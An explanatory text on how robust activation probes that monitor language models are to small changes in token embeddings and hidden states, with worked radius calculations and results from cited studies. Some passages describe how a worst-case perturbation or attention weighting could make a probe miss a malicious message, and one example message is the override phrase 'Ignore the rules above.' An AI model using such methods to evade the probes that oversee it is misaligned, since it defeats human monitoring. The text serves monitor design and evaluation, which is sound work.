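# Stability of probes under small changes to token embeddings and hidden states

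## Tokens, embeddings, hidden states and probes

A language model converts text into vectors, each a list of a few thousand numbers, and computes with them. A probe is a small classifier that takes a vector from inside the model and predicts something about the text, such as whether a request is malicious. Developers now use probes to monitor deployed models, so it matters whether a slight change to the vector would change the prediction. For a given vector and size of change, the probe's prediction is stable if no change of that size or smaller alters it.

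David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, built such a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They trained it to distinguish benign messages (coding questions, customer support) from malicious ones (jailbreaks, scams, instructions planted to hijack the model), using 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. With the threshold set so that 1% of benign messages were flagged, the probe caught 97.4% of the malicious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe flags any score above 1.5 and a malicious message scores 2.0. If one vector inside the model moves slightly, the score might drop to 1.9, which is still flagged, or to 1.4, which is not. The outcome depends on how far and in what direction the vector moves, and on which vector it is, because the model computes many vectors between the text and the probe.

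### From a sentence to a hidden state

A tokenizer first splits a message into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so a short common word is often a single token. The message "Ignore the rules above." plausibly becomes five tokens: "Ignore", "the", "rules", "above" and the full stop. A chat system also inserts its own markers, including one that closes the user's turn. The probe of David and colleagues reads the model at that closing marker, so this example counts it as token six and omits the other markers.

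For each token, the model looks up one row of a table. The rows it looks up are the token embeddings, e₁ to e₆. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each row has 4,096 numbers. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so "rules" gets the same row in a board-game manual as in an attack. The table has about 128,000 rows, so only about that many points in the 4,096-dimensional space are token embeddings.

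The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the arrangement as a residual stream: every token position carries a running vector, and each layer reads from it and adds its result back. Attention moves information from one position to another, in models of this type only from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP works on each position separately. Write h for the running vectors as they enter a layer. In the formulation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, the layer computes

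h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. Before the first layer, h is simply the token embeddings. After any later layer, the vector at a position equals that position's token embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have written there so far. This vector is the hidden state. The closing marker has the same token embedding in every conversation, so whatever its hidden state contains about the message must have arrived through attention.

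Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of these formulas for simplicity, but it bears on what a "small" change is. Each block reads a rescaled copy of the running vector. The Llama 3 design, as *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) sets it out, uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector x by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant γᵢ:

yᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

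Root mean square normalization divides a hidden state x by the root mean square of its entries (plus a tiny constant under the root, to avoid dividing by zero) to give y. Doubling x also doubles the divisor, so y stays the same. The division puts every vector on a sphere of radius √d, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) observes in proposing the method; for 4,096 dimensions the radius is 64. The blocks therefore respond to the direction of a hidden state and hardly at all to its length. The running vector keeps its length, since each block adds its output to the original vector and not to the rescaled copy. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to a hidden state of length 10 turns the hidden state by about 6 degrees, but adding it to one of length 100 turns it by only about 0.6 of a degree. The length of a perturbation is therefore more informative when divided by the length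 of the vector it is added to, which gives the perturbation's relative size.

Let F be the whole computation from the token embeddings to the probe's input, the hidden state h, so that h = F(e₁, …, e₆). David and colleagues take h from layer 31, which they describe as the final residual stream (they presumably count layers from zero), so for their probe F includes every layer of the model.

Many writers reserve the word "embedding" for the rows of the embedding table, but Elhage and colleagues note that people also use it for residual stream vectors at any depth. A claim that a classifier withstands "perturbations in embedding space" can therefore describe an experiment that perturbs the table's output or one that perturbs vectors thirty layers later. From here on, "token embedding" means the vector the model looks up before any layer has run, and "hidden state" means the vector at one position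 after a given layer. Many papers call hidden states "activations".

### The linear probe

A linear probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Comparing the score with a threshold gives the verdict, yes or no. The hidden states whose score exactly equals the threshold form a flat surface at right angles to w, with the flagged ones on one side. Add a vector δ to h and the score changes by w·δ, no more and no less. Movement along the surface leaves the score alone.

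To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the language model, save the hidden states and adjust only w and b. They usually minimise cross-entropy, which is −log p for a malicious text and −log(1 − p) for a benign one, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is the probability of malice computed from the score s. Many pipelines, including those of David and colleagues and of *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), first rescale every entry of h to mean zero and standard deviation one. The probe is still linear in the original h, because a weight wᵢ on a rescaled entry acts as wᵢ/σᵢ on the raw one, where σᵢ is that entry's standard deviation. But a perturbation of length 1 in the rescaled coordinates can have a very different length in the raw ones, so stability figures should be reported with the coordinates used to measure them.

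The threshold is a separate decision that depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose theirs by minimising a weighted mix of false alarms and misses on validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. A threshold chosen on one dataset may be wrong for another, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found for probes that detect harmful requests. Papers often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that a random malicious text scores higher than a random benign one. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so it can't be used to count the verdicts that a shift in scores would change.

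Researchers have trained probes to detect truthfulness, deception and high-stakes interactions, among other things. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) traces how probes went from being a tool of analysis to being part of deployed systems. Probes are attractive because they add little computation, since the model computes its hidden states anyway. Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed probes that now run on user-facing versions of Gemini. They also tested a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. It did better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. In a cascade, a small shift in the probe's score may only move a prompt into the uncertain band, which adds one model call.

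A probe's verdict can be stable and still be wrong. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) makes the point, about detectors of planted instructions, that a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. That may be something other than malice. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, in one independent set.

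Some probes read more than one position. The simplest baseline of Kramár and colleagues averages w·h over all n input tokens, so moving one hidden state by δ shifts the average by only w·δ/n. Unless stated otherwise, "probe" below means a linear probe that reads a single position.

### Measuring a change, and finding the worst one

Two norms, or measures of a vector's size, recur. The L2 norm of δ is its length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest absolute value among its entries. A vector with 0.01 in each of 4,096 places has an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.64.

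An epsilon ball, as defined in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε. Its shape is a round ball under L2 and a cube under L∞. In 4,096 dimensions, the cube's corners are 64 times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces, measured in L2 distance. A claim such as "stable up to ε = 0.01" is therefore incomplete without the norm.

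A probe can be tested against the worst-case perturbation in a ball, the vector that pushes the score furthest toward flipping the verdict, or against a random perturbation of the same length. In thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is close to perpendicular to w, so a random δ barely changes the score. A verdict may therefore survive many random trials and then flip under a chosen vector of the same length. This makes random trials a reasonable model of noise unrelated to the probe but not of an attacker.

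When a change is made directly to the hidden state that a linear probe reads, the worst case under L2 can be computed without a search. It points directly opposite to the probe's weight vector w, and a short formula gives the stability radius, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the probe's classification. A change made earlier passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the probe, so researchers search for the worst case.

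The usual method is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of a loss, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to the wrong answer. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest point in the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) Under L∞, the step commonly uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and moving back means clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the search on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, far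 worse points might exist, and that one can never be certain an attack has found the most damaging example. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves, under conditions on the network and on ε, that the L2 version ends near a local optimum, which may not be the global one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that a single-step search underestimates vulnerability, and according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong search may need thousands of iterations before the estimate is accurate. A successful search therefore proves that a damaging vector exists within ε, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none.

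### Three places to make the change

The change can enter through the text, at the token embeddings, or at a hidden state.

A text edit alters words or characters. If a user types "rulws" for "rules", the tokenizer produces a different token, or two tokens instead of one, and the embedding table supplies the corresponding rows. The token embeddings therefore jump from one row to another, without taking any intermediate values. Researchers usually limit the number of text edits, but the kind of edit matters too. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model robust to a limited number of token substitutions can remain vulnerable to paraphrase. Some attacks use embeddings only to choose which text edits to make. HotFlip, which *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) uses as a test, computes gradients at the token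 embeddings to find the vulnerable positions, then swaps in real tokens, so the model still receives ordinary text.

An embedding perturbation adds a vector to one or more token embeddings without changing the text. For example, adding 0.001 to every entry of e₃, the vector for "rules", gives a perturbation with an L∞ norm of 0.001 and an L2 norm of 0.064. The resulting vector will almost certainly match no row of the embedding table, so a user can't produce it by typing. Making the change requires access to the model while it runs. The probe reads position six, so the change at position three can affect the score only through attention, either directly or through positions four and five.

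A hidden-state perturbation adds a vector δ to the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position. Researchers do this when they steer a model, adding a direction associated with some concept to change the model's behaviour. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic has a similar effect, which Khatri measured. If δ is added at the layer and position the probe reads, the probe's score changes by w·δ. If δ is added at layer 10 and the probe reads layer 31, the layers in between transform it first. In either case, h + δ may be a vector that no text would produce.

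## How far a hidden state can move before a probe changes its verdict

A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b from the hidden state h and flags the message if s is above a threshold t. Adding a perturbation δ to h changes the score by w·δ, so a flagged message loses its flag once w·δ falls to −(s − t). The stability radius is the length of the shortest δ that removes the flag.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a ceiling on the dot product,

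|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the L2 norm. The two sides are equal only when δ is parallel to w. A vector shorter than |s − t|/‖w‖₂ therefore can't move the score as far as the threshold, whatever its direction. A vector of exactly that length can, if it points the right way along w:

δ* = −((s − t)/‖w‖₂²) w

So the L2 stability radius of a linear probe is

r₂ = |s − t| / ‖w‖₂

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a study of image classifiers, interprets r₂ as the distance from the point to the flat surface where the score equals the threshold, and δ* as the perpendicular from the point to that surface. The formula is exact because the score has the same slope, w, everywhere, so the boundary cannot curve closer to the point.

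Most of what follows uses an invented example in which a hidden state has 4,096 entries and length 60, the weight vector w has length 0.5, and the score is 3 above the threshold. The L2 radius is 3/0.5 = 6, a tenth of the hidden state's length. The worst-case vector is −12w, which has length 6 and lowers the score by 12 × 0.25 = 3. If the hidden state rotates without changing length, it must turn at least 5.7 degrees to move a distance of 6, so no smaller rotation can change the verdict.

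The margin of 3 means little without the norm of w, 0.5, because multiplying w, b and t by ten raises the margin to 30 without changing any verdict or radius. A threshold on probabilities must be converted to a score before the margin is computed. Kramár and colleagues compare the threshold with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a threshold of p corresponds to a score of ln(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.5 the threshold score is 0, and a message at probability 0.95 has a margin of about 3.

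Under the L∞ norm, every entry may move by up to ε at once. The worst case moves each entry by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). That sum is the L1 norm of w, so

r∞ = |s − t| / ‖w‖₁

If all 4,096 weights have the same size, each is 0.5/64 ≈ 0.0078. Their sizes sum to 32, so the L∞ radius is 3/32 ≈ 0.094. Changing all 4,096 coordinates by 0.094 gives a perturbation of L2 length 6, which is the same as the L2 worst case. If only 100 weights are nonzero, each of size 0.05, their sizes sum to 5 and the L∞ radius rises to 0.6, while the L2 radius is still 6.

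The same reasoning works for a box whose sides differ in length. Kezins and Ekka (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, drew boxes around the internal representations of known harmful prompts and checked the worst-case point in each. If the classifier still classifies that point as harmful, it classifies every point in the box as harmful. They tested three toxicity classifiers, one of them based on Llama-3.1-8B, and every box contained a point that the classifier would not flag as harmful. This does not establish whether any text produces such a point.

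### Random directions and the factor √d

A perturbation of length 6 in a random direction usually moves the score much less than the worst case of 3. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions sum to 1, so they average 1/4,096. All directions are equally likely, so the vector's component along w has the same average square and a typical size of 1/√4,096 = 1/64. The random perturbation therefore moves the score by about 0.5 × 6/64 = 3/64 ≈ 0.05.

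A typical random vector must have length 384 to move the score by 3, which is 64 times the length of the worst-case vector and more than six times the length of the hidden state. Half of all random directions raise the score, so they never remove the flag at any length. Random noise of length 60, as long as the hidden state, has less than one chance in a billion of removing the flag.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the √d relation for linear classifiers and extend it to curved boundaries whose curvature is small enough. They also study an intermediate case, in which an attacker chooses the best vector within a random k-dimensional subspace. The required length is then about √(d/k) times the worst-case length. If the subspace has 1% of the 4,096 dimensions, the factor is 10 and the attacker needs a vector of length 60, while a subspace with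 a quarter of the dimensions reduces the factor to 2 and the length to 12.

Imperfect knowledge of the probe adds even less to the length of the move an attacker needs. A vector whose cosine with the worst direction is c needs length 6/c to flip the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of 150 probes five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the least similar pair of versions had a median cosine of 0.82. An attacker who aimed at one version would need a move of length 6/0.82 ≈ 7.3 to flip the other. The paper also found that the weight vector had a median cosine of only 0.30 with a vector that nearly coincided with the difference between the two classes' average hidden states. At that cosine, a move straight toward the other class's average would need length 20. The shortest move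 across the boundary can therefore produce a hidden state quite unlike a typical member of the other class.

Real disturbances aren't uniformly random either. When Khatri compared hidden states from runs that differed only in batch size or number format, the rounding noise was largest along the directions in which the data varied most. A probe's weights may or may not lie along those directions, so dividing by 64 gives only a reference value for noise, and the actual effect has to be measured.

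### Four meanings of "stable"

Calling a probe stable can mean that its scores barely change, or that its verdicts, its ranking of messages, or its error rates at a fixed threshold stay the same. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) treats limiting how fast the output may change (Lipschitz robustness) and keeping the predicted class the same as competing definitions of robustness. The ranking and the error rates are properties of a whole dataset, so no calculation on a single message can establish that they are stable.

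A perturbation of length ε changes a linear probe's score by at most ‖w‖₂ε, which is 0.5ε in the running example. Whether the verdict changes also depends on how far the score starts from the threshold. A perturbation of length 0.02 can remove the flag from a message that scores 0.01 above the threshold, while the message 3 above stays flagged even if its score drops by 2.9.

The other meanings come apart just as easily. Take five messages, a threshold of 1.5 and three invented changes:

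| | Before | Every score falls by 1 | Malicious 2 and 3 trade scores | Malicious 3 falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Malicious 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Malicious 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Benign 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benign 2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Verdicts that change | – | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Malicious messages caught | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
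| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

A uniform fall in scores, which happens when the same δ is added to every hidden state, preserves the ranking but halves the number of attacks caught. The trade gives two out of five messages the opposite verdict without changing the error rates or AUROC. In the last column, no verdict changes, but the ranking gets worse because a malicious message drops below a benign one.

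In measurements on real probes, small changes affected some metrics much more than others. When David and colleagues added about three typing errors to each message, AUROC fell by 0.55 percentage points, while the share of malicious messages caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12.0 points. No new threshold restored both the original detection rate and the original false-alarm rate, so the typos must have reordered some messages near the threshold. Khatri compared pairs of runs and found that 2.76% of probe verdicts differed at the twentieth generated token, mostly because the runs had by then generated different text. The numbers of flips in each direction were nearly equal (6,671 and 6,813), so accuracy differed by only 0.31 points.

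A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance at a particular threshold, even when the hidden states don't move. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that error rates can also drift if the benign traffic changes, even when the verdict on every input stays the same.

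The kind of stability that matters depends on what the probe is for. A filter that blocks single requests needs stable verdicts, while a team that reviews the hundred highest scores each day needs a stable ranking, at least near the top. The cascade of Kramár and colleagues has two thresholds, one at each end of the uncertain band. If a flagged message scores 3 points above the upper threshold, and the lower threshold is 2 points below the upper one, the hidden state has to move a distance of 6 before the message is sent to the language model and 10 before it passes unexamined.

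### Standardised inputs

When a pipeline standardises h, dividing each centred entry by its standard deviation σᵢ, the radius formula still applies in the rescaled coordinates, with the probe's weights there. But a ball in those coordinates is an ellipsoid in the original ones:

(δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)² ≤ ε²

The more an entry varies in the training data, the further it may move within the ellipsoid. Khatri notes that a few entries in the hidden states of language models have very large values. The ellipsoid can therefore be far longer in some directions than in others.

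Dividing each entry by its standard deviation changes the worst-case direction as well as the radius. In the earlier example, where every original entry has a weight of 0.0078, if half the entries have a standard deviation of 0.5 and half have 2, the weights on the rescaled entries are wᵢσᵢ, or 0.0039 and 0.0156. Their L2 norm is 0.73, so the radius in rescaled units is 3/0.73 ≈ 4.1. The vector with this rescaled length that reaches the probe's threshold has a length of 8 in original units, and in those units it moves the high-variance entries sixteen times as far as the others. The old worst case has a length of 6 in original units and 8.7 in rescaled units. Because the shortest vector that reaches the threshold depends on the coordinates, an attack search has to use the same coordinates as the stated ε.

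### Nonlinear probes

Some probes put a small neural network between the hidden state and the score. The slope then varies from place to place, and two approximations replace the exact formula. Write g(h) for the score minus the threshold. The gradient estimate pretends that the slope at h continues forever:

r ≈ |g(h)| / ‖∇g(h)‖₂

The Lipschitz bound uses L, a number that the slope never exceeds in the region of interest. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) states that a change smaller than |g(h)|/L cannot alter the verdict.

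The gradient estimate and the Lipschitz bound can differ widely. Suppose a probe has a margin of 3 and its score falls by 0.5 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. After 2 units, another part of the network switches on, and the score then falls by 2 per unit. The score drops by 1 over the first 2 units and by 2 over the next unit, so the true radius is 3. The gradient estimate is 3/0.5 = 6, twice the true radius. With L = 2, the Lipschitz bound is 3/2 = 1.5, half the true radius.

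DeepFool improves on the plain gradient estimate by repeating it. It steps to where the estimate places the boundary, recomputes the gradient there, and continues until the verdict flips. The resulting vector flips the verdict, so its length is at least the radius. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that the method is greedy and may miss the shortest vector. In the imaginary probe, the first step is 6 units long and flips the verdict, so the method stops there, although the boundary is at 3. Still, in their tests on image classifiers, DeepFool found vectors about five times shorter on average than a method that takes one step along the signs of the gradient.

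The Lipschitz bound underestimates how far a hidden state can move before the verdict changes, sometimes by a lot. A common way to compute L is to multiply together the largest possible stretch of each layer. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains that the resulting certificate may be very loose because a tight L is hard to obtain, and even a tight one describes only the worst behaviour nearby. Using a constant for the neighbourhood of one input instead of the whole space gives larger guarantees, up to eight times as large in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017). Finding the exact distance is harder. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a proof that complete verification of ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers and set negative ones to zero, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

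A more flexible probe isn't necessarily more stable. David and colleagues used a small neural network as a probe at the same position as their linear probe. The same typos lowered the neural network's catch rate by 12.5 points and the linear probe's by 12.0.

### Probes that read many tokens

When a probe combines scores from many positions, its radius depends on how many of those positions the perturbation is allowed to change. Suppose the message has 200 tokens, the combined score is again 3 above the threshold, and ‖w‖₂ = 0.5.

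If the probe averages the scores of all 200 tokens, a change to only one token needs length 6 × 200 = 1,200 to flip the verdict. That is twenty times the length of the hidden state, so in practice no small change to a single token matters. If every token can change, a change of length 6 to each is enough, and averaging gives no protection. If ε limits the length of all 200 changes concatenated into one vector, the corresponding length is 6 × √200 ≈ 85.

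Taking the maximum token score means that missed detections and false alarms require different perturbations. To clear a flag, a perturbation has to lower every token that scores above the threshold. One token scoring 3 above it requires a single vector of length 6, and ten such tokens require ten vectors. A false alarm requires raising only one token, so the token closest to the threshold sets the radius. Longer messages have more tokens that could be close to the threshold. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also lists a compromise that averages the scores in a sliding window and takes the highest average. With ten-token windows, one token has to move by at least 60 to lower a window's average by 3, and this doesn't affect high-scoring windows that don't contain the token.

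Attention probes are less predictable. They compute a weighted average of token scores, and the weights depend on the hidden states through a learned query vector q. A token's share of the total weight is proportional to e^(q·h), where h is its hidden state. Suppose 200 tokens start with equal shares and q has length 0.5. Moving one token by 16 along q adds 8 to its exponent and multiplies its weight by about 3,000, which raises its share to 94%. If that token's score is 3 below the threshold, the probe no longer flags the message. Under plain averaging, one token had to move by 1,200 to remove the flag.

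David and colleagues compared several of these designs under typing errors. When the errors clustered near the end of the message, the catch rate fell by 12.0 points for the probe that reads only the closing marker and by about 0.5 for the attention and maximum-based probes. With a typo in every second word, the single-position probe lost 6.9 points, the attention and maximum-based probes just under 4, and a probe that averages a small network's output over all tokens lost 16.8. This pattern fits how averaging works, since an average dilutes a change at one token but passes on a change at all of them. David and colleagues attribute the attention probe's results to its ability to shift weight away from corrupted tokens. Typos are not chosen to exploit q, however, and an attacker who can write to hidden states could use the same weighting to make a token of their choice determine the verdict.

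### The share of a dataset that stays stable

Each message has its own radius, so a dataset has a distribution of radii. For a given ε, the stable share is the fraction of messages whose verdict stays the same under every perturbation of size ε or less. This share is at or near 100% at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines its complement, the margin curve, which gives the share of points within ε of the boundary.

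For a linear probe, computing the curve takes one division per message. With ‖w‖₂ = 0.5, the five messages in the table (before any change) have radii of 5, 1, 0.6, 2 and 5. The stable share is 100% for ε below 0.6, then 80% up to 1, 60% up to 2, 40% up to 5, and zero from 5 on. One of the verdicts that are stable at small ε is wrong, because the probe misses Malicious 3 even before any change. To account for such errors, Göpfert and colleagues define a second curve, the robustness curve, which gives the share of messages that the classifier gets wrong after some change of size at most ε, including no change. Here it starts at 20% and reaches 40% at ε = 1. For a monitor, it also helps to draw the curve for correctly flagged malicious messages alone, because an attacker wants to flip those verdicts.

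Comparing two probes at a single point on the curve can mislead. Suppose probe A has a radius of 3 on every message, and probe B has a radius of 1 on half of them and 10 on the rest. At ε = 2, A is stable on all messages and B on half. At ε = 5, A is stable on none and B is still stable on half. Comparing average radii can also mislead, because B has the higher average, 5.5 against 3, even though a smaller change can flip its verdict on half of the messages.

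Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such crossings in published image classifiers. They compared four methods of robust training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under L∞ perturbations of the pixels. At ε = 1/255, ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error of the four, 38%, while another method had 43%. At 8/255, ordinary adversarial training had the highest error, 92%, and that other method had the lowest, 73%. They also prove that for any two separate sets of ε values, there are data and two classifiers such that each classifier has the lower error on one of the sets. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that they reviewed, 12 reported results for only one ε.

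Some of their curves changed slope near the ε used in training, which may mean that training had pushed points only just past that distance. Training a probe for a larger radius could produce the same effect, which a test at the training ε alone would miss.

The choice of norm affects comparisons between probes. For a single linear probe, Göpfert and colleagues show that changing the norm only rescales the ε axis, because multiplying any L2 radius by ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ gives the L∞ radius. That factor is 1/64 for the probe with equal weights and 1/10 for the probe with 100 active entries. Two probes with identical L2 curves can therefore have L∞ curves that differ by a factor of more than six in ε.

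## How a change to token embeddings reaches the probe

Suppose the perturbation enters before the first layer and the probe reads a later one. Stack the token embeddings of a message into one long vector e, and call the perturbation η, to keep it apart from a change δ made directly to the hidden state. The score is now

s(e) = w·F(e) + b

The exact radius for a direct change to h depended on the score having the same slope at every h. F contains every layer up to the probe, so the slope of s(e) differs between messages and between points in a ball around one message.

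### The first-order radius

Over a short enough distance, F is close to a linear map. The Jacobian J is the matrix of that map: its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of h changes as entry j of e changes. For the six-token message "Ignore the rules above." in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, J has 4,096 rows and 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 columns. A small η changes the hidden state by about Jη and the score by about

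w·(Jη) = (Jᵀw)·η

This is again a dot product with a fixed vector, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

r ≈ |s − t| / ‖Jᵀw‖₂

For a flagged message, the worst direction in which to change the token embeddings is −Jᵀw, which lowers the score fastest. Jᵀw is the gradient of the score with respect to the token embeddings, so one backward pass through the model computes it without forming J. If the change is measured in the L∞ norm, the estimate of the smallest change that flips the probe's decision has the L1 norm of Jᵀw in its denominator.

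In the running example, the margin is 3, w has length 0.5 and the direct radius is 6. If Jᵀw has length 20, the embedding radius is about 3/20 = 0.15, which is forty times smaller. The two radii are much closer relative to the lengths of the vectors they apply to. For a token embedding of length 1, a change of 0.15 is 15% of its length, while for a hidden state of length 60, a change of 6 is 10%.

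The gradient has a separate piece for each token, so the same backward pass also gives a radius for changing each token alone. If the six pieces are equally long, each has length 20/√6 ≈ 8.2, and the radius for "rules" is 0.37.

The estimate can be badly wrong in either direction, and attention is a common reason. An attention head assigns a number, called a logit, to each token it reads, and the softmax function turns the logits into weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head reads two tokens, A and B. Full weight on A would add 4 to the probe's score, and full weight on B would subtract 4. A's logit is 6 higher than B's, so A has 99.75% of the weight. Suppose also that a perturbation in the worst direction reduces this gap by 10 per unit of length. At the starting point the weights barely change and the score falls by only 0.2 per unit of length, so the first-order radius for a drop of 3 is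 3/0.2 ≈ 15. In fact, a perturbation of length 0.55 is enough, because it reduces the gap to 0.5 and the score by 3.

If the two logits start out equal, the slope is 20 per unit. For a margin of 5, the estimated change needed to flip the verdict is then 5/20 = 0.25. But no change to this head's attention weights can flip it, because moving all the weight to B lowers the score by only 4.

A first-order radius is therefore best treated as a prediction and checked by running the model on e + η for the predicted η, then searching further with projected gradient descent.

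### What each component does to the change

Each block adds its output to the running vector, so it contributes a factor I + B to the Jacobian, where I passes the change on as it is and B is the block's response to it. The model's 32 layers have 64 blocks. Multiplying out the 64 factors gives one term in which the change bypasses every block and 2⁶⁴ − 1 terms in which it passes through at least one. The bypass keeps a change at its own position. The probe reads at the closing marker, so a change to that token's embedding reaches the probe in full, along with whatever the blocks add. A change to "rules" can reach the probe only by passing through one or more blocks.

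Normalisation comes before each block. To first order, RMSNorm removes the part of a small change parallel to the running vector x and multiplies the rest by √d/‖x‖, then by the learned constants. In 4,096 dimensions, √d/‖x‖ is 64 for a token embedding of length 1 and about 1.07 for a hidden state of length 60. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, so it removes any change that adds the same amount to every entry.

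A perturbation that changes only an embedding's length can still affect later blocks, because the residual path preserves the change. Suppose a perturbation lengthens an embedding from 1 to 1.1, and the first block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The block would add the same vector without the perturbation, but the sum now points 2.7 degrees away from where it would have pointed, so the next block's output changes.

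Attention moves the change to other positions. Write xⱼ for the normalised vector at position j, Pᵢⱼ for the weight that position i gives to it, and x̄ᵢ for the weighted average of everything position i reads. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, work out the derivative. If xⱼ changes by a small ηⱼ at an earlier position j, the head's output at position i changes by about

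Pᵢⱼ V (ηⱼ + c (xⱼ − x̄ᵢ))

where V is the matrix the head applies to what it reads and c is the resulting change in the logit. The first term copies a share of the change. The second comes from the shift in the weights, which pulls the output toward xⱼ or away from it. Both are proportional to Pᵢⱼ, so a token with almost no weight has almost no first-order effect through that head, although a larger change might raise its weight. A change at position i itself also alters the query, which shifts all of that position's logits at once.

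The MLP multiplies the normalised vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. If the function is ReLU, a unit whose input is −0.1 outputs zero. Raising the input by 0.05 leaves the output at zero, while raising it by 0.3 produces an output of 0.2. Doubling a perturbation therefore doesn't simply double the change in the MLP's output, because different units switch on and the change can point in a new direction.

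### Why layer-by-layer bounds guarantee so little

The Lipschitz bound for nonlinear probes also applies to F. If every change to the embeddings moves the hidden state by at most K times the length of that change, then no η shorter than |s − t|/(‖w‖₂K) can change the probe's verdict. When K is computed by multiplying the bounds for each layer, the result is much looser than it is for a small probe.

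A change grows by the full product only if each layer stretches it as much as it can and the stretched change then points in the next layer's most sensitive direction. If one map multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the next map does the reverse, each has a constant of 10 and the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged. The overestimate gets much worse with depth. If each of 64 blocks has a constant of 1, adding the residual path gives a bound of 2 per block and 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, overall. The certified radius in the running example would then be 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

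Trained transformers can have very large Lipschitz bounds. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a 145-million-parameter transformer whose bound was kept below 10 throughout training. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. When a model trained with the same method matched the baseline's accuracy, its bound was 10²⁶⁴. The bound is an upper limit on sensitivity computed from the weights, and the model's actual sensitivity may be many orders of magnitude smaller.

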